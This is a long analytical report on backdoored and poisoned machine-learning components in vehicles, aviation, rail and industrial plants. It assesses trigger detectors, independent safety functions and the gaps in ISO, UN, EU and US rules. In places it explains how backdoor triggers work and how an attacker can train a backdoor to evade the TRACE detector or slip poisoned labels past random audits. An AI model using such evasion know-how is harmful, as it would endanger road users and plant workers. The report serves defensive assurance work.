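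TRACE was less accurate when the trigger was a combination of two ordinary things, such as a person and an umbrella. Its F1 score for this attack was between 0.72 and 0.83 in the four tests in the table and two others. An attacker could bring such a trigger to a street without attracting attention.

An attacker who knows about TRACE can also train the backdoor to evade it. In one such test, where the backdoor made objects disappear, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58, close to chance, and the attack still worked 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues regard the lower success rate as evidence that TRACE resists these attacks. But an attacker who can try several times might accept a 75% success rate if TRACE can barely detect the backdoor.

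False alarms are another obstacle on the road. If TRACE's precision and recall were both 0.88 in a test where half the images contained triggers, it would have flagged 12% of the clean images. At 30 frames a second, that would mean more than three false alarms every second. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

The paper lists the extra time as a limitation but gives no delay in seconds. Its recommended settings are 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs. According to the supplementary material, these numbers count queries, so TRACE runs the detector 80 extra times for each image. If each run took 10 milliseconds, 80 runs in sequence would take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 11 metres. Checking 30 frames a second would require 2,400 extra runs a second. Parallel processing would shorten the delay, but the researchers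 used a machine with four powerful desktop graphics cards.

The published version of TRACE is therefore poorly suited to checking every frame in a moving car. It could check recordings after a drive, or protect a slower machine that can wait for the result. A later method, *ODPure* (2026), tries to remove the trigger by damaging and then reconstructing each image. It is slower than TRACE, taking about 15 seconds per image, and the paper suggests using it for offline safety audits.

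Methods that read a model's internal signals can be much faster. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a monitor for robot-arm models that adds about 13 to 15 milliseconds to a model call of about 110 milliseconds, or about 35 milliseconds when it suspects a trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model's internal signals during a normal run, because a vehicle has no time for heavy computation. A manufacturer could use either method, but an operator who can see only the model's outputs could not.

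### Functions that override the component

Chemical plants and refineries commonly have safety-instrumented systems, which shut down, or "trip", equipment when a measurement passes a limit. A typical system has its own sensor, logic controller and valve. On a storage tank, for example, a separate switch near the top detects the rising liquid, and the safety controller closes the inlet valve. The ordinary control system, including any learned component, cannot prevent the trip if engineers have kept the two systems properly separate.

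Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does a similar job in cars. It uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver has not (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). It is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the US, according to the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road-safety regulator, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*. Performance varies between systems. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes a standard, not yet binding on carmakers, that would require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour.

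Runtime assurance is a more general design. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. For a car following another, the rule could be to take over when

gap ≤ vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, τ is the delay before braking starts and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance lost during the delay, and the second is the distance lost while braking. The complex controller can do anything it likes as long as the gap stays larger than this.

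Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. US Air Force F-16 fighters have had a related system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. Mobileye's written safety rules have a similar role in cars, while the layer that checks Waymo's planned paths is partly learned and so harder to verify.

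### An argument in four premises

A safety function can stop a backdoor from causing harm even if nobody knows that the backdoor exists. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The function does not share poisoned data or sensors with the component.
2. It measures the hazard that the backdoor creates.
3. It acts in time.
4. Its fallback, the action it takes or the state it puts the machine in, is safe.

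If all four are true, the type of trigger makes no difference. This is an advantage over TRACE and the searches before deployment, which depend on how the backdoor behaves.

**Independence.** The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 illustrates the first premise, although no attacker was involved. A gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling, and the control-room alarms depended on the same gauge, so none sounded. The tank also had an independent high-level switch, but workers had unknowingly left it disabled, and the tank overflowed. A backdoored level monitor could likewise prevent alarms that rely on its output from sounding. A working switch with its own sensor would close the valve in either case.

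Whether a car's emergency brake still works when the main perception model fails depends on where the brake gets its data. If a small reflective plate makes a lidar network miss the car ahead, a brake that relies on radar can still measure the gap correctly, but one that uses the main model's list of objects cannot. NHTSA has proposed procedures to verify that automatic emergency braking systems can detect their own malfunctions and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Such a check can find a broken sensor but may miss a backdoor, because a backdoored network is running as it was trained to.

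The lane-keeping attack by Burbano and colleagues, which pushed the car partly into the next lane, is harder for an emergency brake to counter. A brake that detects vehicles and pedestrians ahead doesn't measure lane position, so it might not respond until an oncoming car was in front of it. A second lane sensor would detect the car leaving its lane, unless the patches on the road misled it too.

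A function may also measure the right thing only in good conditions. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that automatic emergency braking systems in 2025 model-year cars struggled at high speed and in low light in NHTSA's tests. An attacker could exploit the low-light weakness by acting at night.

**Acting in time.** In the cruise-control example, the backdoored car was closing on the car ahead at 5.4 metres per second just before the crash. Suppose an emergency brake responds after 0.5 seconds and then slows the car at 6 metres per second squared. If the car ahead holds its speed, the brake needs

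5.4 × 0.5 + 5.4² / (2 × 6) = 2.7 + 2.4 = 5.1 metres

The cars do not collide if the gap between them is at least about 5 metres when the system detects the danger. The minimum gap would be 7.6 metres on a wet road that halved the braking force. It would be 9.5 metres even on a dry road if the system first waited 0.8 seconds for a TRACE result.

In the simulation, however, the car ahead slowed because its cruise controller copied the attacker's braking. If it slowed at 2.5 metres per second squared, the attacker's maximum in that run, the distance needed would be about 9.3 metres. The target gap was 15 metres, so an emergency brake could probably have prevented this crash, but only if it reacted well before the gap fell to 5 metres.

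Other hazards leave more or less time to respond. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs 23 metres to stop for a stationary pedestrian under the same assumptions. After a half-second delay, there is almost no time left to respond to a sudden swerve. The tank in the earlier example, filling at 9 centimetres a minute, would overflow more than three minutes after the level reached a switch 30 centimetres below the rim.

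Braking is not always a safe fallback. When NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in 2023, it had received 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road. According to Land Line, some trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. A vehicle behind could have hit them. An attacker could cause the same braking deliberately with a backdoor that makes a component detect false obstacles, if the emergency brake relies on that component's detections.

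This premise conflicts with the previous one, because a system that brakes earlier has more time but will also brake more often for no reason. The main US carmakers' association makes a similar argument against the new standard. According to Boursorama, it considers the requirement to avoid collisions at 62 miles an hour unrealistic and says the rule would make cars behave unpredictably. Carmakers have a commercial interest in weaker rules, but the Freightliner complaints suggest that false braking is a real problem.

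In a plant, closing an inlet valve usually makes a tank safer, but stopping the cooling water could make a hot reactor more dangerous. CISA and its partners recommend being able to return to traditional automation or manual control. They also warn that operators who depend on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The traditional controller needs checking too, because it would also be faulty if engineers computed its gains from the same poisoned records.

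### Investigating an accident

What investigators can learn after an accident depends on what the machine recorded. A car's ordinary event data recorder saves a few seconds of data such as speed, throttle and braking. This data can show that the car did not brake, but not what its software detected.

Automated test cars record much more. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators established from its logs that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and had changed its classification of her several times. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, a separate safety function, while its own system was driving. There was no sign of a backdoor in that case, but a search for one would start with similar logs.

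For plants, CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. Without the inputs, nobody can reconstruct what caused the outputs. They also recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. An investigator could then tell the model's commands apart from those entered by an engineer or intruder.

With the saved images and the exact version of the model, investigators could reproduce the failure. They could erase a suspicious object from the image to see whether the detector then finds the pedestrian, and add the object to hundreds of other images. If the model missed 3% of pedestrians in the original images and 90% after the object was added, that would be strong evidence that the object causes the failure. It would not prove that anyone planned the failure, because a natural trojan can have the same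 effect.

Investigators would therefore need to examine the training data, which may not settle the matter either. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studies controllers computed from recorded measurements, some of which an attacker may have altered arbitrarily. It shows that nobody can detect or identify such poisoning from the dataset alone. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a protected copy of the data or new measurements from the same machine. The paper's method, Secure DeePC, first controls the machine using only protected records, then uses measurements from operation to reconstruct the rest.

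This result concerns controllers, and poisoned images may leave clearer traces. Investigators could search the training set for pictures of the suspicious object and check whether they are labelled wrongly. But a batch of wrong labels could also come from an honest mistake by one annotator or a fault in the labelling software. If the backdoor came from another company's base model, investigators may not be able to get the data that explains it.

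Evidence can also disappear. If the trigger was a sign on another car, it leaves the scene with that car, and a software update may replace the model before anyone suspects the model was at fault. To attribute the accident to an attacker, investigators would have to trace the failure to particular training examples or altered weights, then establish who changed them and that the change was deliberate.

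## Assurance practice in road vehicles, aviation and rail

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Makers of cars, aircraft and railway signalling already write them for ordinary hazards. An assurance case that covers poisoning would have to support five claims about a learned component.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence leaves open |
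|---|---|---|
| The data can be trusted | Records of who collected and labelled each recording; protected second copies; checks of labels against other sensors | A contributor may have staged a false scene before recording it |
| Nobody tampered with the training | Signed code and settings; a second training run that gives a matching model | A base model from another company may already contain a backdoor |
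| Someone has inspected the model | Searches for triggers; accuracy for each class | Triggers of a type that nobody searched for |
| Its failures are contained | Tests in which engineers force the worst plausible output and an independent safety function has to respond | Hazards that the safety function does not measure |
| Its updates are controlled | Digital signatures; a record linking each installed model to its training run; new checks after each retraining | A correctly signed file can still contain a backdoor |

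How much each claim in an assurance case matters depends on the system. Engineers can check a cruise controller's three gains by recomputing them from a protected copy of the recordings, and this one step supports most of the case. They can't do this for a driving model with inherited weights and millions of training videos, so its case would rest mainly on inspection and containment.

### Faults, weak performance and attacks

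Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one written jointly with the engineering society SAE International, divide a car's dangers by cause. The examples in the table apply the documents to a stop-sign recogniser.

| Document | Cause of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory error changes one of the network's weights |
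| ISO 21448 (2022) | Insufficient specification or performance | The network misreads faded signs because it saw too few in training |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks | An intruder replaces the model file |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors and weak outputs of AI components | Annotators mislabel a batch of signs |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the development must be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that the standard requires makers to justify their confidence in software tools and reused software, and calls the standard fault-oriented. A backdoored network has no fault in this sense, since it computes exactly what its weights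 specify.

ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera system that fails in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults that ISO 26262 covers (ISO, 2022). Suppose 250 pictures of stop signs in a training set carry the label "speed limit". If an annotator made the mistake by accident, the resulting misreadings fall under ISO 21448. If someone bribed the annotator, the standard does not apply because the cause is an attack, even though the pictures, labels and finished model could all be identical.

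An annotator bribed to mislabel training data falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The standard defines a threat scenario as a potential cause of compromise to an asset's cybersecurity properties, such as its integrity, that could lead to harm (ISO/SAE, 2021). A trained model in a production car is such an asset, and an attack that corrupts it through its data is such a threat scenario. The standard also requires carmakers and suppliers to agree on who does which security work. It calls for evidence that an organisation's tools do not harm security, which a strict auditor could extend to labelling and training software.

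Systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, "can be considered" but are not in the standard's scope. Training data is usually stored on such systems, so poisoning can happen outside that scope. The standard also prescribes no particular technology. *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a presentation by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the standard's requirements for verification and validation as "very high-level". A follow-up report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, should give more guidance, but none of it will be mandatory. A carmaker could therefore comply by listing data poisoning as a threat and judging it unlikely, without searching the model for a trigger.

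### A specification for AI that leaves out the attacker

ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data in the most detail. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and covers a dataset's safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Other clauses address assurance arguments, confidence in training software, and the approval of retrained models. Work done to follow the standard could provide much of the evidence for the five claims.

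However, ISO (2024) limits the document to dangers caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. None of its clause headings mentions attacks or poisoning, though the text could still mention them briefly. The introduction's table of related publications includes both safety standards but not ISO/SAE 21434.

The specification also does not cover the development of AI components outside the vehicle, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Both exclusions seem to apply to a vision-language model that labels driving videos in a data centre.

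Checks meant for honest mistakes can easily miss deliberate ones. Suppose the 250 false labels are in a set of a million pictures, and a maker checks 1,000 at random. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

Even then, the maker might do nothing, because one wrong label in 1,000 is an error rate of 0.1%, which would meet many quality targets. An attacker's labels matter because they all train the model to make the same mistake, which an error rate doesn't measure.

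The general wording of the security standard therefore covers deliberate poisoning on paper, but the methods for examining a dataset are in a safety document written on the assumption that nobody is trying to deceive the examiner. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, calls security an important prerequisite for safety and expects data to become more important for security. Another comparison, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), found that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. It singled out UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, for explicitly naming vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

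ISO could narrow the gap fairly easily. It has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, an older report that ISO/PAS 8800 draws on, already includes malicious input. *Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements* (Zachos and Seifert, 2025) describes resilience to such input as one of that report's six desirable properties.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

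Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, a carmaker must obtain type approval before selling a new model, and UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of that approval. The carmaker must have an approved cybersecurity management system and must assess and treat the risks to each vehicle type.

An annex to *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists threats that the assessment must consider. They include software engineered to enable an attack and software corrupted before an otherwise sound update process begins. Either description fits a backdoored model. The annex has no separate entry for poisoned training data, so an approval authority would have to rely on the general entries to raise it.

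The regulation corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority. Its scope is similarly limited. In 2019, a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said the work did not aim to specify technical solutions or secure systems outside the vehicle, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN documents on vehicle rules.

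Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the maker to keep records of the software versions in each approved vehicle type and to protect updates against tampering. These duties support the claim that updates are controlled, at least once a model leaves the maker. The flaw in Unitree's robots, which accept altered update files as genuine, would probably breach such a rule if one applied to robots. But Regulation 156 sets no requirements for how the maker trains the model, so it does not address a backdoor planted in training.

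### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One version falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the US, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

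The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027.

The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a co-chair of the drafting group whose remarks are recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for the 1998 agreement.

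These tests examine how the whole vehicle drives. They can support the claim that failures are contained, but they are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger. A safety case could include where the training data came from and the results of a trigger search, but the summary does not list either as a requirement.

The European Commission has proposed indicators for in-service monitoring that would warn of danger before a crash, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. On a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, this distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a dormant backdoor would cause no near-crashes, so the indicators would stay normal until someone used the trigger.

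Several governments want the rules to cover AI in more detail. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end models because it is hard to see how they work and hard to find root causes after an accident. The UK has considered approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. One independent audit of the supplier could then serve many carmakers, but the UK's paper on this also warns that information might be withheld. Suppliers might withhold training records in particular, because they treat them as trade secrets.

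A separate UN group on AI lists data poisoning in its April 2026 catalogue of 23 risks. The catalogue matches each risk to documents that might help manage it, such as ISO/PAS 8800, NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act (GlobalAutoRegs has a summary). The group's draft reference document also lists data poisoning, under data management. Neither document is binding on manufacturers.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that group's most concrete measure so far, an audited management system for AI. It would cover the data lifecycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. It would not require AI tests for individual products or new approvals for updated models, which would save makers a great deal of work but make assurance depend more on the audit. If, for illustration, each release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of admitting a backdoor, the chance of admitting at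 least one over five years of monthly releases would be about 6%.

### The EU AI Act and the US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The EU AI Act of 2024 includes duties that a critic might find missing from the vehicle rules. Providers of high-risk AI systems must document where their data came from and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components, which would include a backdoored base model.

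But these duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act exempts products that have their own approval laws, including cars, civil aircraft and railways, from nearly all of its direct requirements. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Until it writes such rules for vehicles, a carmaker that ignored the Act's passage on poisoning would not breach the Act by selling an approved car.

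The US has no type approval, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include safety cases, testing and data governance, but none is specifically about cybersecurity or training data.

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a binding rule that prohibits carmakers from importing or selling passenger vehicles with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027. It covers software that connects the vehicle to outside networks and software for automated driving, but Level 2 driver assistance doesn't count as automated driving. Carmakers must declare that they comply and keep records to support the declaration.

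This rule excludes some potential attackers, but poisoned data can come from anywhere, including an American supplier's own fleet. The rule also takes little account of how developers build models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, derives from weights trained by Alibaba, a Chinese company. The rule exempts open-source software if all of its human-readable source code is available, unless a company has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the modified version. Weights have no human-readable source in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear from the wording how the rule would treat an American driving model adapted from Chinese weights.

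| Road rule | Origin of training data | Testing of the model | Management process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155 | Not specifically | Tests of security measures, no specific search for backdoors | Yes |
| Regulation 156 | No | No search for backdoors | Yes |
| Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Not listed as a separate duty | Tests of the whole driving system | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not directly for approved vehicles | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, with the same limit |
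| US connected-vehicle rule | No, only the origin of software and hardware | No | Declarations and records |

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators are closer to asking for a dataset's history. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. EASA developed the approach in a series of concept papers, whose second edition appeared in 2024.

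Under the 2024 paper, an applicant sets requirements for data quality, including where the data came from and how to trace it through each processing step. The applicant must also protect the data from corruption in storage and transmission. Under separate objectives for attacks, the applicant identifies security threats specific to machine learning, including threats to the datasets, then chooses controls and verifies that they work. Together, these objectives address trusted data and untampered training more directly than any of the road rules.

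Traceability and integrity controls don't prevent someone from falsifying data when it is first recorded. Suppose an airline's maintenance staff upload pictures of engine blades to train a crack detector, and one of them marks cracked blades with a dab of paint and labels them sound. The record would be traceable and uncorrupted but would still contain the false labels. Finding the tampering would require a second inspection of the same blades or a search of the finished model for a backdoor.

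EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and SAE have drafted a joint process for certifying machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The process focuses on models that are trained before use and then frozen, so an aircraft would not learn from data collected in service. Freezing prevents attackers from poisoning a model through such learning, though each new version still needs new certification evidence. The draft requires engineers to specify and verify datasets and keep them under version control, much as they do with software.

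Aviation handles deliberate attacks in a separate set of standards, led by ED-202A and its US equivalent DO-326A, which cover unauthorised electronic interference that could affect an aircraft's safety. Much as in cars, machine learning and security have separate processes. EASA's objectives partly connect the two by listing threats to datasets alongside data quality. However, these objectives are still guidance and proposals, and most of the learned components now near approval give advice to people.

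### Trains

Railways have no published equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800. The nearest is a combination of general European standards: EN 50716 for railway software, EN 50129 for electronic signalling safety cases, and TS 50701 for cybersecurity.

Safety cases are established practice in railway signalling, and an independent assessor normally reviews them. The assessor could ask where training data came from or request the results of a search for backdoor triggers. But engineers wrote the signalling standards for software whose behaviour follows from a specification. They can trace each requirement in such software to code and a test, whereas a network that recognises people on the track has no line of code for "person". TS 50701 adapts industrial security methods to railways, such as dividing a system into zones and controlling the connections between them. Those methods could protect a server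 that holds training data, but they do not show whether the data was already poisoned when it arrived.

For now, this matters less than on the road, because conventional signalling usually keeps trains apart without learned components. The standards would come under more strain if a railway relied on a learned camera system to stop a driverless train for a person on an open line, since signalling does not detect people.

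### Published evidence of practice

There is little public evidence that anyone has included poisoning in a real assurance case, though industry engineers know of the threat. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) list training-data poisoning as a possible attack on object detectors and on software that predicts the health of electric-car batteries. They cite the traffic-cone attack on lane detectors by Han and colleagues as proof that such attacks are practical in the physical world. Two of the three work for HORIBA MIRA, which sells security testing and advice, so they have a commercial reason to take the threat seriously.

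A published safety study of a similar battery component shows that a known threat can still be missing from a safety case. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned estimator of a battery's remaining charge, and treats the two as sufficient for a system without complex sensors. Both are safety standards, and the framework that relates them adds only ISO 21448. An attacker who taught the estimator to report a full battery as half empty could cause overcharging, and a safety case built from these standards alone would have no obvious place to discuss the attack.

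General advice on safety cases for learned components is similar. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data-quality assessments, robustness evaluations and performance under diverse conditions as the new evidence these safety cases need. It does not list a search for backdoor triggers.

Approval authorities may know more than the public does. At least 14 days before granting a first approval under Regulation 155, an authority must upload information about its cybersecurity assessment to a shared database. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment, according to guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The exchange is between authorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has asked a carmaker about poisoned data. NVIDIA has published descriptions of its data filters and access limits, but these descriptions do not show that the controls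 would stop an attacker.

### Whether existing processes are enough

Carmakers can reasonably argue that they need no special rule. Regulation 155 already obliges them to manage the risk of attacks, whether or not its annex names each one. Regulation 185 will require evidence that the whole driving system poses no unreasonable risk, including risk from backdoors. A detailed rule would also become outdated. If regulators in 2022 had required a search for small patches, carmakers might now be running that search while attackers used reflective plates or the movements of other cars. OICA, the international association of carmakers, welcomed the UN rules on automated driving.

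Carmakers have supported some guidance on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in March 2024 their international association, OICA, wanted the UN forum to endorse a guidance document on AI in vehicles, while Canada and the European Commission thought endorsement unnecessary at that stage. In January 2026 Canada's representative still urged caution, advising experts to work with industry and not to treat regulation as mature enough.

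Critics reply that auditors can't assess a process unless they know what a good one looks like. The proposal to create the UN's AI group, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, states that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development. The problem is worse for backdoors than for ordinary errors, because a poor process for detecting backdoors can go years without a visible failure. By contrast, a poor process for collecting pictures of faded signs will eventually lead to misread signs, which the auditor can learn from.

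The makers are right that a list of prescribed searches would soon be out of date, but that doesn't justify requiring no evidence at all. Without prescribing a technology, a rule could require a maker to document the origin of its data and base models, search each release by a method it chooses, and report what the search could not detect. Of the road rules described here, only the EU AI Act has specific duties on both data origin and poisoning, and those duties do not apply directly to approved cars.

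Makers could also measure how well their process works. ISO/SAE 21434 already recognises penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks. For a learned component, a small team could secretly add harmless poisoned examples to a copy of the training data and see whether the usual checks find them or the backdoor they produce. If the checks caught all 20 independent attempts, the maker could be 95% confident of missing no more than about 14% of attacks of the same kind. This assurance is modest and would provide little evidence about a new type of trigger, but an auditor could compare the figure between companies and from year to year.

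## Assurance practice in industrial plants and utilities

Most industrial plants are one of a kind, whereas a carmaker obtains approval for one vehicle type and then builds thousands of identical cars. A water company, for example, assembles its plant from pumps, controllers and software from many suppliers. It therefore has to do much of the checking itself, although it usually knows less about a learned component than the supplier does.

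### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven partners wrote their guidance on AI in operational technology for such buyers. Under its four principles, operators should understand how AI can fail, consider whether the plant needs it at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Before buying a complex new system, they should check whether an established technology would do the job.

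The agencies want operators to protect plant data against intentional or accidental poisoning. Operators should know where their training data is, keep it under their own control, limit who can modify it and find out how suppliers use it. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back into the plant. These steps protect recordings from the operator's own plant, but not data that the supplier collected elsewhere before the sale.

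The buyer depends on what the supplier discloses about that data. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require suppliers to describe a product's AI features and the origin of its models, and to warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. They also recommend asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components. The minimum contents of this list are the same for AI as for other software, so it would name the program library that runs a neural network but could leave out the base model and the datasets. The G7's cybersecurity group has discussed additional entries for AI.

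Once the system is running, operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. A threshold based on the model's average performance would catch gradual degradation but could easily miss a backdoor. A limit on the process itself, such as the level in a tank, is therefore more useful against an attack.

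The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because the models can invent plausible but false information. Following this advice also limits the harm that a backdoored language model could do.

A less helpful example from the agencies is a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for incorrect predictions is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the model to report a failing generator as healthy, and an operator who copied the example might not think to test for that error.

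All of this advice is voluntary. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the guidance, so some large firms know about the problem, but they may not follow the advice. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly aimed at office IT. They direct operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body. One of these, TS 104 223, sets baseline security requirements, including that developers document the sources of their training data and publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) for the models they share. A matching hash, like a digital signature, proves only that the file is the one the developer released.

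### Functional safety and industrial security standards

Plants follow safety standards that apply whether or not a component uses machine learning. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, gives each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as closing the valve on an overfull tank, the level limits how often it may fail when needed. A level 2 function may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands.

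These probabilities describe random hardware failures. The standard would class a backdoor as a systematic failure, because it comes from how the component was made and recurs whenever the conditions are the same. IEC 61508 controls systematic failures by prescribing methods for specification, design and testing. Its 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, which it does not recommend at levels 2 to 4. That entry covers one narrow use, but the standard has few accepted methods that a maker could use to justify putting a neural network inside a safety function.

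IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as refineries. It separates the ordinary control system, where a learned controller would normally go, from the safety-instrumented system that can override it. Designers must assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously at least about once every 11 years, unless it meets the safety standard itself.

Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond once in 200 demands. The expected accident rate is then

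0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years

A backdoor invalidates the first number, because the attacker decides how often the control system fails. If the attacker used the trigger every week, the accident rate would be 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 a year, or about one accident every four years. Staff would notice weekly emergency shutdowns and probably disconnect the model within a month or two. The attacker's first attempt would have a 1 in 200 chance of success, so the safety system still gives good protection if the attacker cannot reach it. In 2017, intruders did reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using the Triton malware.

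IEC 62443 is a series of industrial security standards for preventing unauthorized access. Under it, engineers divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and give each zone a security level. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. If engineers use records from a level 1 archive to tune a controller in a level 3 zone, a fairly unskilled intruder could alter the controller by tampering with the archive. The archive should therefore have the same security level as the controller.

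Another part of the series covers how suppliers develop their products, including the security of components they obtain from others. An auditor could treat a base model as one of these components. A certificate would show that the supplier follows a sound process, but it would not prove that a particular set of weights is free of backdoors.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are now extending functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI, each of which gives a backdoor a different effect:

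- **AI inside a safety function:** A backdoor could disable the protection itself.
- **Equipment controlled by AI, with a conventional safety function guarding it:** A backdoor could cause a dangerous command, but the safety function could still stop the equipment.
- **AI that helps to design a safety function:** A backdoored design tool could introduce a fault into a product that contains no AI.

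A successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses. Engineers should use it together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The UK standards body, BSI, says its scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That would improve on ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves attacks out. The series was still in development on 11 April 2026, when the comment period closed on a committee draft of its worked examples, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

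### What binds suppliers and operators in the EU

Four EU laws matter most for industrial buyers and suppliers.

| Law | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines and their safety components | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
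| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connectable hardware and software | 11 December 2027 for most duties |
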